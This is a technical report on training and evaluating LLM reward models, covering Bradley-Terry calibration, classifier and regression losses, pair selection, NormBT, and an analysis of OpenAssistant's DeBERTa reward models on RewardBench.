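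A temperature T fitted on pairs calibrates only pairwise probabilities. Dividing a single score by T and applying the sigmoid gives a number between 0 and 1, but it can't be read as the probability that the response is good, because the score still contains the prompt's free constant, which could put the result anywhere in that range. Lambert at one point describes a reward model as outputting the probability that a text is of high quality, with the essential qualification that this means being the chosen one of a pair. For uses that need an absolute confidence, such as deciding whether to pass a question to a stronger model, Roitman recommends a separate calibration layer on top of the score. Fitting that layer requires different labels, which record whether single responses were acceptable.

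*Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) tests Bradley-Terry reward models on more than two responses at a time. It uses RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench, where most prompts come with four responses, one of them correct. The natural extension of the pairwise formula divides each response's exp(r) by the sum of exp(r) over all candidates. For A, B and C, this gives probabilities of 0.653, 0.293 and 0.054 of being the best. Adding C leaves the ratio of A to B at 2.23 to 1. Under this formula, a third candidate never changes how two others compare, but people's preferences between two options sometimes change when a new option makes one of them look better.

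A single temperature also assumes that the model is overconfident to the same degree everywhere. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), which deals with models that score individual reasoning steps, describes a more flexible alternative called isotonic regression. It replaces the sigmoid with a rising step function fitted to the held-out data, so it can correct large and small score differences by different amounts. But it still applies one curve to all prompts. If a model is overconfident about poetry and underconfident about arithmetic, the two errors can cancel and produce an overall T close to 1. Fitting a separate temperature for each type of prompt fixes this, if there are enough held-out pairs of each type.

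## Whether the Bradley-Terry loss is needed, and which pairs it learns from

Calibration matters only to developers who use the predicted probabilities. Best-of-N needs only the order of the scores, so a simpler loss that gets the order right would work equally well. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) make this argument and test it in more than 12,000 training runs in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, the conference version of their paper on the Bradley-Terry model.

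### One comparison per response

Sun and colleagues start by contrasting Chatbot Arena with a preference dataset, where each response usually appears in only one comparison. Estimating N strengths takes at least on the order of N log N random comparisons. Ignoring a constant factor, that is about 630 for the Arena's 130 chatbots, and the Arena has about 1.7 million. A preference dataset with 40,000 pairs contains 80,000 responses, for which N log N is about 900,000, so it has less than a twentieth of the comparisons it would need. Even with enough comparisons, estimating a separate strength for each response would not provide a way to score new responses, which is what a reward model is for.

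This requirement does not apply to a reward model because it only has to learn one function, from the embedding (the vector that summarises the prompt and the response) to the score. The proof mentioned earlier, that the model's predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the number of pairs grows, gives an upper limit on the error (a risk bound). The bound assumes that training comes close to the lowest loss the network can reach. With more pairs, it shrinks faster if the reward varies more smoothly with the embedding, and more slowly if the embedding has more dimensions.

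At realistic embedding sizes, the bound guarantees very little. Apart from logarithmic factors, it is proportional to n^(−s/(s+d)), where n is the number of pairs, d is the number of entries in the embedding, and s grows with the smoothness of the reward. With s = 4 and the 768 entries of BERT-base, ten times as many pairs would lower the bound by 1.2%. Real reward models learn much faster than that, probably because preferences depend on only a few directions in the embedding. So the theorem explains why sparse comparisons can work at all, but developers can't use it to decide how many to collect.

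A small error in a predicted probability p produces an error in the score difference that is about 1/(p(1 − p)) times as large. An error of 0.01 shifts the score difference by 0.04 when p is 0.5, but by about 0.2 when p is 0.95. Sun and colleagues conclude from this that annotators should compare responses that are fairly close in reward.

### When the order is enough

Sun and colleagues call a reward model order consistent if it gives the higher score to whichever of any two responses has the higher true reward. This is a weaker requirement than matching the Bradley-Terry probabilities. They also make a weaker assumption about annotators, which is that annotators guess when two responses are equally good and make fewer mistakes as the gap in true reward widens.

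They also prove that if a model agrees closely enough with noisy labels, it mostly agrees with the true order too, but the proof requires agreement with more than 85% of the labels. On the older preference datasets, reward models agree with at most 60% to 70% of the labels, so the theorem doesn't apply and the support for order consistency comes from the experiments.

Whether a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly depends on how a developer uses its scores. For best-of-N, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) measures a reward model's error by how often it gets pairwise comparisons wrong. The paper argues that if we can only learn about the reward through comparisons, it is unclear whether a true numerical reward exists beyond the ranking.

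Reinforcement learning needs more than a correct ranking. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training with policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, is slow when a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the language model writes. Scores of 0.02, 0.012 and −0.005 rank the three responses from the worked example correctly, but they are a hundred times smaller than the original scores and produce a gradient a hundred times smaller. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation would remove this particular difference.) A more accurate reward model can therefore be worse for training, and the best reward model for one language model may not be the best for another.

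### A classifier for single responses

The alternative that Sun and colleagues propose is to break up the pairs. Every chosen response gets the label "win" and every rejected response the label "lose". An ordinary classifier then learns to predict the label from the prompt and a single response, and its output before the sigmoid serves as the reward. With a neural network, a pair contributes the loss

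L = −log σ(r_c) − log σ(−r_r)

The model can keep the same encoder and scalar head, since only the loss changes.

If the classifier gets both labels right, the chosen response scores above zero and the rejected one below, so their order is right too. But the order can be right when a label is wrong. Suppose response A scores 2.0, response B scores 1.2, and the annotator chose A. The order is correct, and the Bradley-Terry loss is 0.371. The classifier's loss is 1.590, mostly because B was rejected but has a positive score. Subtracting 1.6 from both scores lowers the classifier's loss to 1.026 and leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged. The classifier's loss therefore also determines the constant that can be added to both scores without changing the Bradley-Terry loss.

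This still doesn't make scores comparable across prompts. If both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, every prompt contributes one win and one loss, so the prompt alone can't predict whether a response wins. The score then measures how a response compares with other responses to that prompt.

The classifier estimates the probability that a response beats a random opponent. Suppose a third of the opponents are as good as A, a third as good as B and a third as good as C. By the probabilities in the earlier table, A would win 70.5% of its comparisons, B 55.2% and C 24.3%. The corresponding scores are 0.87, 0.21 and −1.13. The order is unchanged, but the gaps have shrunk from 0.8 and 1.7 to 0.66 and 1.34. The order is only reliable if all responses are compared with a similar mix of opponents. If good responses were mostly compared with other good ones, the classifier would underrate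 them.

### The 12,000 runs

Sun and colleagues used two Anthropic datasets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness, each with about 42,000 training prompts. Six language models wrote the responses: Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and a fine-tuned version of each. A public reward model, the "gold" model, supplied both the true quality and the labels. A label favoured the better response with probability σ(β × gap), where the gap is the difference in gold scores and a larger β simulates a more careful annotator. Raising β from 0.5 to 10 reduced the share of wrong labels from 38% to 5%. They also varied the number of pairs from 5,000 to 40,000, and ran every set-up with five random seeds.

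The researchers could do so many runs because none of them trained a language model. Gemma 2B converted each response into an embedding once, and the reward models worked from these fixed embeddings. The researchers tested three kinds of reward model: a small three-layer network with the Bradley-Terry loss, the same network with the classifier's loss, and LightGBM, a standard program that builds classifiers from decision trees. Training one model took less than 30 minutes on a single processor core. To evaluate each model, the researchers had it pick the best of 500 responses to each test prompt and measured how much the gold score improved.

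With 40,000 pairs and β = 1, both classifiers generally did better than the Bradley-Terry network, and their performance fell less as the noise increased. The Bradley-Terry network did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The classifiers did better at every dataset size, but the main test of size adds little because it kept β at 1, a noise level that already favored them.

In these experiments, the classifiers beat the Bradley-Terry model on noisy labels even though the simulated annotators followed the sigmoid exactly, as the model assumes. However, all runs used one default configuration, and a Bradley-Terry network tuned for noisy labels might have done as well. Real preference data is probably closer to the noisy end of the range, so the classifier is worth trying, especially as it requires changing only a few lines of code.

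### Comparing answers to different prompts

Neither loss requires the two responses in a pair to answer the same prompt. An annotator could compare answers to two different questions and judge which one answers its own question better. The free constant c(x) would then no longer cancel, and the labels would help make scores comparable across prompts.

Sun and colleagues argue that such labels would also be more accurate, because quality varies more between prompts than within one. If annotators follow the sigmoid with β = 1 and the quality gap is normally distributed around zero, 67.5% of labels are correct when the gap has a variance of 1, 72.5% when it is 2 and 77.8% when it is 4. The paper gives these as variances of a single response's quality, but the percentages fit the variance of the gap, which is twice as large. If average quality varies as much from prompt to prompt as individual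 responses do around that average, pairing responses at random across prompts doubles the variance of the gap. Starting from a variance of 1, that would raise accuracy from 67.5% to 72.5%.

In the experiments, pairs from different prompts produced better reward models than pairs from the same prompt, for all three kinds of reward model. To find out why, Sun and colleagues had the gold model rank ten responses to each prompt. When they paired the two middle-ranked responses, same-prompt training often produced a reward model that was useless for best-of-N, and pairing across prompts helped a great deal. When they paired the best response with the worst, the advantage of cross-prompt pairs mostly disappeared. Randomly chosen responses to one prompt were about as close in quality as the middle-ranked ones, so ordinary datasets probably have the same weakness. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) also report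 in *Reviving The Classics* that cross-prompt pairs make labelling more efficient, but they belong to the same research group, so this is not an independent check.

The gold model gives every response a number, so it can compare responses to different prompts as easily as responses to the same prompt. For a person, judging whether a poem is better as a poem than a proof is as a proof seems much harder than choosing between two poems. If people make many more mistakes on such pairs, the gain in accuracy could vanish. The experiments can't settle this because they rest on the assumption that only the quality gap affects how hard a comparison is. A developer should therefore run a small trial with human annotators before collecting a full dataset of such pairs.

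### The distance between two responses

The choice of pairs also matters after the data is collected, since some pairs have far more influence on training than others. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, trace part of this influence to the distance between the two summary vectors. The gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to the head's weights w is −(1 − σ(Δ)) · (h_c − h_r), as in the update derived earlier. Its norm, which is the length of this vector, is

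‖∇L‖ = (1 − σ(Δ)) · ‖h_c − h_r‖

The first factor is the prediction error, the probability the model gave to the rejected response. The second is the distance between the two representations, which doesn't depend on whether the model ranked the pair correctly.

If both responses in a pair have equal scores, the prediction error is 0.5. For two such pairs, one with summary vectors a distance of 1 apart and the other 10 apart, the gradient norms are 0.5 and 5. The scores change even more unequally, because a step with learning rate η changes a pair's own score difference by η times the prediction error times the distance squared. The change is 0.5η for the close pair and 50η for the distant one.

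A distant pair that the model already ranks correctly can produce a larger gradient than a close pair that it ranks confidently wrong. For example, the gradient norm is 1.19 for a pair with a distance of 10 and a score difference of 2, but 0.95 for a pair with a distance of 1 and a score difference of −3.

The formula is exact only for the head. For the rest of the network, Xie and colleagues derive an upper limit that is also proportional to the distance, under a smoothness assumption. An upper limit doesn't prove that distant pairs get large gradients, so they measured the correlation between the distance and the whole network's sensitivity to a pair. It was 0.93 for gemma-2b-it. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it was 0.68 at the start of training and 0.93 later. Among RewardBench's categories, Reasoning had the shortest distances and the smallest gradients, as expected when correct and buggy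 code differ by a token or two.

### NormBT

To correct the imbalance, Xie and colleagues multiply each pair's loss by a weight:

weight = μ / (‖h_c − h_r‖ + ε)

Here μ is a running average of the distance over recent batches, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training treats the weight as a constant, so the model can't lower its loss just by moving the vectors apart. With μ = 5.5, the pairs at distances 1 and 10 get weights of 5.5 and 0.55, and both gradient norms become 2.75. This method, called NormBT, adds almost no computation because the model has already produced both vectors.

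They fine-tuned all parameters of both models for one pass over about 80,000 pairs. The pairs came from either Unified-Feedback, a large mixture of public datasets, or Skywork, a smaller curated collection. The averages below cover RewardBench's four main categories.

| Model and training data | Reasoning, Bradley-Terry | Reasoning, NormBT | Average, Bradley-Terry | Average, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
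| gemma-2b-it, Unified-Feedback | 75.41 | 80.71 | 72.25 | 73.57 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Unified-Feedback | 71.70 | 76.93 | 74.70 | 76.96 |
| gemma-2b-it, Skywork | 77.46 | 80.71 | 78.63 | 80.12 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Skywork | 67.05 | 74.60 | 80.31 | 81.48 |

Reasoning improved by 5.3 percentage points on average, while the other categories moved by less than 3 points in either direction. In a repeat with 40,000 pairs and five random seeds for each method, Reasoning improved by 5.16 ± 2.13 points and the other three categories hardly changed. The paper reports a Bradley-Terry average of 75.24 for Llama on Unified-Feedback, but the four category scores average 74.70.

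Gradient clipping, a routine cap on the size of each update, provides some of the same gain. It raised gemma-2b-it's Reasoning score from 75.41 to 77.96, about half of NormBT's improvement, though the exact share is uncertain because these are single runs. NormBT also did better in a best-of-N test with up to 402 responses per prompt. On RM-Bench, a benchmark of subtle differences, it raised the overall score from 57.87 to 58.98, but the code score stayed at 50%, which is chance. These results therefore don't show that NormBT teaches a model to judge code in general.

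### Close pairs with unreliable labels

With a frozen encoder, the effect of distance is hard to see as an error, though Xie and colleagues describe it as a bias. In that setting, training the head is a logistic regression on h_c − h_r, and a pair whose difference is ten times as large carries up to a hundred times as much Fisher information about the weights. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, the unweighted loss makes the best use of that information in a large dataset. Shen and colleagues use Fisher information to decide which pairs annotators should label, looking for pairs that cover the embedding space well and have moderate score differences. The case for NormBT therefore depends on its results with fully fine-tuned models, where the vectors also have to change.

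There is also a good reason to give some close pairs weak updates. Two responses can be close because one contains a small, decisive mistake, or because they are near-duplicates and the annotator chose almost at random. Suppose the scores are equal and the label is right with probability q. Averaged over possible labels, the update in the right direction is then (q − 0.5) times the distance. The factor q − 0.5 is 0.45 for a bug that a test can detect, with q = 0.95, and 0.05 for two paraphrases with q = 0.55. Any single label gives an update with a factor of 0.5, so for the paraphrases nearly all of the update is noise. NormBT enlarges the updates for both kinds of pair equally.

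Xie and colleagues acknowledge this risk but expect it to be small in their own data, which is mostly curated or labelled by people and excludes pairs with identical ratings. RewardBench can't show much of the harm, because its Reasoning labels are checkable and attending to tiny differences improves a model's score there. A developer with noisier data could restrict the extra weight to close pairs with trustworthy labels, such as those where a program passed or failed its tests or several annotators agreed. Xie and colleagues also tried multiplying NormBT's weight by the difference between the two responses' ratings, a rough measure of how clear the preference was. With this change gemma-2b-it averaged 73.36, against 73.57 without it. The rating differences didn't help, though there may have been little noise left to remove once the ties were gone.

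### Small encoders

Neither Sun and colleagues nor Xie and colleagues trained a BERT-size encoder. The classifier experiments used fixed embeddings from a 2-billion-parameter decoder, so they apply most directly to a frozen encoder with a small network on top. Full fine-tuning gives a model far more room to memorise wrong labels. DeBERTa-v3-base has 184 million parameters, and a typical dataset has tens of thousands of labels. Memorisation could make the classifier's tolerance of noise more valuable, or it could outweigh the difference between the two losses.

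When NormBT is applied to a small encoder, the distance has to be computed from the vectors that the head reads. When Xie and colleagues computed it from averaged token vectors while the head read the last token, the Reasoning score fell to 70.97, below plain Bradley-Terry training. A DistilBERT model with average pooling should therefore use the averaged vectors, and a model that reads the CLS token should use the CLS vectors. Xie and colleagues also used stochastic gradient descent, in which doubling the gradient doubles the step, whereas most developers fine-tune encoders with Adam, which rescales each parameter's steps by the size of its recent gradients. Adam would even out differences between whole batches but not between pairs in the same batch, so there might be less for NormBT to correct.

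*From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) trained 60 reward models on DeBERTa-v3-base with five losses, including Bradley-Terry and NormBT. Its settings, which offer a tested starting point, were 99,926 pairs, batches of 32, a learning rate of 0.00002 and one pass over the data. The study tested three versions of soft targets, which replace a firm label with a probability. With the Bradley-Terry loss, all three left accuracy within one percentage point of training on the original labels.

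## OpenAssistant's DeBERTa reward models

OpenAssistant was a volunteer project, organised by the German non-profit LAION, to build an open chat assistant like ChatGPT. It released its first reward models in January 2023, and they are probably still the best-known open reward models built on encoders. *Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025) used one as a baseline for newer encoder models that process both responses together. OpenAssistant published accuracies for several encoders on the same datasets, and other researchers later tested one of the models on data it was not trained on, so we can compare its published accuracy with its accuracy on new data.

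### Datasets, encoders and loss

OpenAssistant's *reward-model-electra-large-discriminator* (2023) and OpenAssistant's *reward-model-deberta-v3-base* (2023) both date from 15 January 2023, when a contributor with the username theblackcat102 uploaded them. Across the series, the developers used four public preference datasets:

- **WebGPT comparisons**, from OpenAI. People compared answers that a language model had written with the help of a web browser.
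- **Summary feedback**, also from OpenAI. People compared summaries of the same text.
- **Synthetic instruction pairs**, from a Hugging Face user called Dahoas. Language models wrote the responses, and the dataset's name points to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, as one of the writers.
- **HH-RLHF**, from Anthropic. People compared an assistant's replies for helpfulness or harmlessness.

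OpenAssistant tried DeBERTa-v3 in its base and large sizes, along with two encoders this report has not yet covered, ELECTRA-large and DeBERTa-v2-xxlarge. ELECTRA introduced the training task of spotting replaced tokens, which DeBERTa-v3 later adopted. DeBERTa-v2-xxlarge is from an earlier generation of DeBERTa and has 1.5 billion parameters. The reward model "deberta-v3-large-v2" is not based on DeBERTa-v2; the final "v2" means it is the second reward model built on DeBERTa-v3-large. Below, "version 2" refers to this reward model.

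The sample code on version 2's model card, OpenAssistant's *Reward model trained from human feedback*, shows that the design is the plain scalar one.

OpenAssistant's model cards don't state the loss. The best evidence is *Reward model on deberta-v2-xxlarge (1.5B)*, in which theblackcat102 describes training that model on human comparisons and trying to replicate InstructGPT as closely as hardware and data allowed. For InstructGPT, OpenAI had annotators rank four or more responses to a prompt, then applied the Bradley-Terry loss to every pair in the ranking. Putting all pairs from one prompt in the same batch reduced computation, since four responses give six comparisons but need only four runs of the encoder. theblackcat102 used the same batching, which would have little purpose without a loss on comparisons.

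The loss is very likely Bradley-Terry, but this is an inference from a sibling model, not a published formula. In robinsongh381's Hugging Face discussion thread *Train Code*, theblackcat102 answered a request for the training code with a link to the project's repository. A later commenter found that the link no longer worked.

The settings for the xxlarge model are public. theblackcat102 trained it with two passes over the data, a learning rate of 0.000002 and a limit of 512 tokens. Each of eight GPUs processed one prompt at a time and accumulated gradients over 12 steps, for a total of 96 prompts per update. The learning rate is a tenth of the one that worked for EvalForge's much smaller DeBERTa-v3-base model.

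theblackcat102 also gives an example. Someone just out of prison asks for suggestions. A sympathetic reply scores −1.34, and a reply that calls the person a scumbag scores −2.09. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.75 means a 68% chance that an annotator prefers the sympathetic reply, which seems very low for such an easy pair. The code for ranking responses also overrides the model in one case: if a response contains at most three different characters, it gets a fixed score of −4. theblackcat102 doesn't explain this, but presumably the model could not be relied on to give empty or degenerate responses a low score.

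### Accuracy on the validation pairs

OpenAssistant reports the following pairwise accuracies, in percent, on held-out pairs from each dataset. The last column combines information from several model cards.

| Reward model | WebGPT | Summaries | Synthetic | HH-RLHF | HH-RLHF in training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-large | 59.30 | 68.66 | 99.85 | 54.33 | No |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 59.07 | 66.84 | 99.85 | 54.51 | No |
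| DeBERTa-v3-large | 61.13 | 72.23 | 99.94 | 55.62 | No |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, version 2 | 61.57 | 71.47 | 99.88 | 69.25 | Yes |
| DeBERTa-v2-xxlarge | 58.67 | 73.27 | 99.77 | 66.74 | Yes |

On version 2's card, the developers write that they trained all the models on the listed datasets, which would include HH-RLHF. This can't be right for the older models. The first large model's own card, also titled *Reward model trained from human feedback*, lists only three datasets and gives no HH-RLHF results. The ELECTRA and DeBERTa-v3-base pages are tagged with the same three. The accuracies also fit the older models not having been trained on HH-RLHF, since those three score between 54% and 56% on it, while the two models that were trained on it score 67% and 69%.

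The first large model had therefore learned from two sets of human preferences and one synthetic set, but its accuracy on a new set of human preferences was only 55.62%. This was probably slightly better than chance, since even with only 1,000 test pairs it would be more than three standard errors above 50%. Very little of what the model had learned about summaries and web answers carried over to an assistant's replies.

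Adding HH-RLHF to the training data raised accuracy on that dataset by 13.6 percentage points, to about the maximum that annotator disagreement allows on older test sets. The other three accuracies changed by less than one point. Evidently the encoder could learn another kind of preference but had lacked the data. OpenAssistant doesn't say whether anything else changed between the versions, but a jump on one dataset alone would be hard to explain without the added data. These results don't show that version 2 generalises better, because it was trained on HH-RLHF and the model card adds no unseen dataset to replace it.

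### The warning in the synthetic pairs

Every model gets at least 99.77% of the synthetic pairs right. OpenAssistant suspected that accuracy is this high because a "surface pattern" makes the chosen and rejected responses trivial to tell apart.

This is plausible given how such datasets are usually made. Suppose a strong language model wrote every chosen response and GPT-J wrote every rejected one. A reward model can then rank every pair correctly by detecting which model produced each response. If GPT-J's responses tend to repeat themselves or break off in mid-sentence, the reward model can use those flaws to rank the pairs without assessing whether either response answers the question.

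The xxlarge model in the table ranks 99.77% of the synthetic pairs correctly, although theblackcat102 lists none of them among the xxlarge model's training data. If these are the same model, which the names suggest but don't prove, ordinary preference data is enough to teach a model the pattern. That would be expected if GPT-J's responses were simply bad, so the synthetic pairs might be easy rather than misleading. Either way, a score of 99.9% doesn't show how well the model compares two decent responses.

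The synthetic pairs also distort averages. The first large model averages 77.8% over its three training datasets but 66.7% without the synthetic one. The pairs may also harm training, since the model can learn to rely heavily on a cue that never contradicts the label. In best-of-N, a single language model writes all the candidates, so a reward model that has learned to distinguish writers may choose among them by length or polish.

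A developer can check for this with little compute by training a second classifier on the responses without the prompts, or only on the response lengths. If that classifier's accuracy is also close to 100%, a reward model will learn little from the pairs about whether a response fits its prompt.

### Base against large, ELECTRA against DeBERTa

Three of the models were trained on the same datasets, so comparing them mostly isolates the effect of the encoder. DeBERTa-v3-large scores higher than DeBERTa-v3-base by 5.4 points on summaries, 2.1 on WebGPT and 1.1 on HH-RLHF. ELECTRA-large scores lower than DeBERTa-v3-large by 3.6 points on summaries and 1.8 on WebGPT. It is only slightly ahead of DeBERTa-v3-base, which has little more than half as many parameters.

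The differences on summaries are probably real, but OpenAssistant doesn't report the size of its validation sets or results from repeated runs, and a 2-point gap could easily be noise on a set of 2,000 pairs. We also don't know how much the developers tuned each encoder. With those reservations, the table supports DeBERTa-v3-large over the other two. It also suggests that the choice of encoder mattered less than the data, since no change of encoder came near the 13.6-point gain from adding HH-RLHF.

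The xxlarge model has more than three times as many parameters as version 2. It does better on summaries but worse on WebGPT and HH-RLHF. Its training data also included rankings by OpenAssistant's own users, so we can't attribute these differences to size. All five models score within 3 points of one another on WebGPT, where noisy labels seem more likely than model size to limit their scores.

### Version 2 on RewardBench

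Pan reports version 2's RewardBench accuracy as 82.8% on Chat, 38.5% on Reasoning and 73.4% on Safety, for an overall score of 64.9%. Lambert and colleagues earlier reported 83.2% on Chat, 22.8% on Chat-Hard, 34.0% on Reasoning and 75.1% on Safety.

The two sets of figures don't agree on Chat. Pan describes her Chat score of 82.8% as a weighted average of Chat and Chat-Hard, but the earlier figures average about 49%. Her figure looks more like a score for the easy Chat items alone, though this is a guess. With 49% in its place, the overall score would be about 54%, which would make the model look much weaker in Pan's comparison with her own.

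Version 2 does worst on Chat-Hard, where its 22.8% is the lowest score of any model that Lambert and colleagues tested. It scored the right response higher in only 14 of the 319 adversarial pairs, in which the wrong response is well written but off the point. A model whose scores depended on polish and little on the prompt would produce this kind of result.

Results on one of the Chat subsets suggest that version 2 also uses length as a cue. It scored 41.1% on a subset where Lambert and colleagues had matched the average length of chosen and rejected responses, against 99.0% and 96.8% on two similar subsets without the matching. More than ten other models scored above 90% on the length-matched pairs, so the difference in quality was detectable.

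Version 2 is relatively strong on safety. It preferred a refusal in 99% of the pairs with offensive requests and 82% of those with dangerous ones. It also preferred an answer in 83.2% of the pairs with harmless requests, so it hadn't simply learned to favour refusals. But it scored only 40.4% on another set of requests that a model should refuse.

### Why Reasoning falls below chance

Version 2 scores 34.0%, so it must fairly consistently score wrong answers above correct ones. A difference between the two halves of the Reasoning category partly explains this.

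In the code half, the correct and buggy programs are nearly identical, which leaves few surface cues. For the mathematics half, Lambert and colleagues paired a human-written reference solution with an incorrect one from a language model, so the two can also differ in style, layout and length.

| Subset | Pairs | Version 2's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 447 | 4.3% |
| Python | 164 | 100.0% |
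| JavaScript | 164 | 90.9% |
| Go | 164 | 82.3% |
| Rust | 164 | 57.9% |
| Java | 164 | 50.6% |
| C++ | 164 | 0.6% |

The code subsets average 63.7%, which is above chance, but mathematics counts for half of the category and pulls the total down to 34.0%. Version 2 gave the language model's wrong solution the higher score in about 428 of 447 mathematics pairs, so its scores evidently distinguished the two kinds of solution almost every time.

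It is unclear what the model responded to. Lambert and colleagues warn that the format of the Reasoning pairs may contain spurious cues, and they designed the benchmark so that chosen responses are the same length as rejected ones or shorter. A reward model that gives higher scores to long, fully worked solutions would then favour the language model's text. The synthetic training pairs may have taught version 2 to favour the style of a strong language model. But ordinary human preference data may be enough to produce the bias, because a 3-billion-parameter reward model whose name indicates training on HH-RLHF scored 10.7% on the same mathematics pairs. Small size alone doesn't explain the bias, since a later OpenAssistant reward model, a decoder with 1.4 billion parameters, scored 95.1% on the same pairs.

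We also can't infer from this result how well version 2 would do in best-of-N on mathematics problems, where all the candidates come from one language model and there is no contrast between human and machine writing.

The code scores are odder, because version 2 got every Python pair right and all but one of the C++ pairs wrong. The six code subsets contain the same 164 programming problems, so a preference for some surface feature should affect both languages in roughly the same way. The gap looks to me like the result of a fault in the evaluation, such as a difference in how the software formatted or scored the inputs, but I know of no confirmation.

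 Scoring those pairs again with the sample code from version 2's card would be a quick test.

Results on RewardBench's Prior Sets follow the same pattern as the first model's HH-RLHF score. Version 2 ranks 76.7% of the summary pairs and 70.9% of Anthropic's helpfulness pairs correctly, and its training data included both kinds. It scores 52.0%, about chance, on a small Anthropic set covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and 33.8% on the Stanford Human Preferences data, whose labels come from Reddit users' votes. Training on similar data didn't always help, though, as version 2 scores only 56.4% on Anthropic's harmlessness pairs.

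## Training on ratings or on comparisons

OpenAssistant's reward models learned from comparisons. Papers often call a model trained on absolute ratings a "regression reward model", although only the loss differs. (The win-or-lose classifier described earlier is a third loss for the same head.)

A developer can end up training with a regression loss without noticing. Hugging Face's Transformers library treats a classifier with one output as a regression model by default and returns the squared error if it receives labels. Someone who labels chosen responses 1 and rejected responses 0 will therefore train on squared error, not the Bradley-Terry loss. To use the Bradley-Terry loss, the developer has to leave out the labels and compute the loss from the two responses' scores. Defaults can change, so the installed version is worth checking.

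### Two ratings, two losses

For a response with rating a, the squared error is

L = (r(x, y) − a)²

and its derivative with respect to the score is 2(r − a). For a pair, the Bradley-Terry loss is −log σ(r_c − r_r), as before.

Suppose an annotator uses a scale from 0 to 4, where 3 means mostly helpful and 4 perfectly helpful, and rates response A 4 and response B 3. The model scores them 2.0 and 1.2. Rating regression treats the two ratings as separate training examples, with errors of −2.0 and −1.8 and a total squared-error loss of 4.00 + 3.24 = 7.24. Both derivatives are negative, so training raises both scores. Bradley-Terry training turns the ratings into one pair in which A is the chosen response. The loss is 0.371, and training raises A's score but lowers B's, which regression would have raised.

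Squared error reaches zero at scores of 4 and 3. The Bradley-Terry loss is still 0.313 at those scores, and minimizing it on this pair alone would push the scores apart indefinitely.

It helps to split the squared error into two parts. If e_A and e_B are the errors on the two responses, then

e_A² + e_B² = (e_A + e_B)²/2 + (e_A − e_B)²/2

The first part measures how far the pair's average score is from its average rating (the level). The second measures how far the score difference is from the rating difference (the gap). Only the gap affects which response ranks higher.

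| Scores of A and B | Squared error | Part from the level | Part from the gap | Bradley-Terry loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 1.2 | 7.24 | 7.22 | 0.02 | 0.371 |
| 4.0, 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.313 |
| −1.0, −2.0 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 0 | 0.313 |
| 9.0, 3.0 | 25.00 | 12.50 | 12.50 | 0.002 |
| 3.4, 3.6 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.798 |

In the first row, the model ranks the pair correctly and gets the gap almost right, so nearly all of the squared error comes from the level. The last row has a tenth of that error, but the order is wrong, so best-of-N would pick B. A regression model's validation loss can therefore fall a lot without its ranking improving. A developer who trains on ratings but wants to use the model for best-of-N should also track pairwise accuracy.

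### What ratings add and what they bring with them

Squared error fixes each prompt's constant, so a score of 0 means "not helpful" and a 3 is meant to mean the same on every prompt. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) found that their regression models' scores mostly stayed within the 0 to 4 range of the training ratings. Their best Bradley-Terry model's scores on RewardBench ran from −33.5 to 2.7, and a response scoring −15 was equally likely to be the chosen or the rejected one. They therefore recommend regression for filtering data with a fixed cut-off.

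Ratings also keep ties and strength of preference, which are lost in chosen-or-rejected labels. A rating doesn't require a second response for comparison, so a developer can use ratings of single responses from a log or a feedback form.

The main disadvantage of ratings is that people use scales differently. Suppose a lenient rater would give response A a 4 and response B a 3. If a stricter rater, who marks everything one point lower, rates A and the lenient rater rates B, both responses receive a 3 and the difference between them disappears. If the stricter rater marks two points lower, the order reverses. In a comparison, one person sees both responses, so strictness cancels, just as the prompt's constant does. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had people and GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI chat model, rate the same responses from 1 to 7. People gave a large share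 of them a 7, while GPT-3.5-Turbo did so in fewer than 5% of cases and mostly gave 5 or 6. If a regression model were trained on a mixture of the two, its target scores would depend partly on who did the rating. Subtracting each rater's average would remove some of this effect, provided the raters saw responses of similar quality.

Ratings are also coarse. When Bansal and colleagues turned ratings into comparisons, 57.4% of the pairs were ties using GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings, and 40.8% were ties using human ratings. Annotators often prefer one response even when the ratings are equal. In the data that Wang and colleagues collected, they did so consistently in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. Squared error trains the model to give both responses in such a pair the same score, despite that preference.

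### RoBERTa-Large on both kinds of feedback

Bansal and colleagues mostly used a 7-billion-parameter decoder as their reward model, but they repeated the main experiment with RoBERTa-Large. The repeat is one of the few direct tests of ratings against comparisons on an encoder.

They collected about 5,200 instructions and had Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, write five responses to each. GPT-3.5-Turbo then rated 24,600 responses individually from 1 to 7 and compared 46,500 pairs. It judged each pair in both orders, and if its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Nearly half the pairs were ties, which left roughly as many usable comparisons as ratings. The comparisons cost $600 and the ratings $150.

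Bansal and colleagues trained one RoBERTa-Large model on the ratings and another on the comparisons. For the first, they rescaled the ratings to between 0 and 1 and passed the model's score through a sigmoid before taking the squared error. The sigmoid preserves order, so applying it doesn't change which response best-of-N picks. They trained the second model with the Bradley-Terry loss, excluding ties.

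For the test, Alpaca-7B wrote 64 responses to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model selected the response it scored highest for each instruction. GPT-3.5-Turbo judged these selections against responses by DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, again in two ways. Under ranking evaluation, it compared the two responses and chose one. Under rating evaluation, it rated each response separately, and the higher rating won. A tie counted as half a win.

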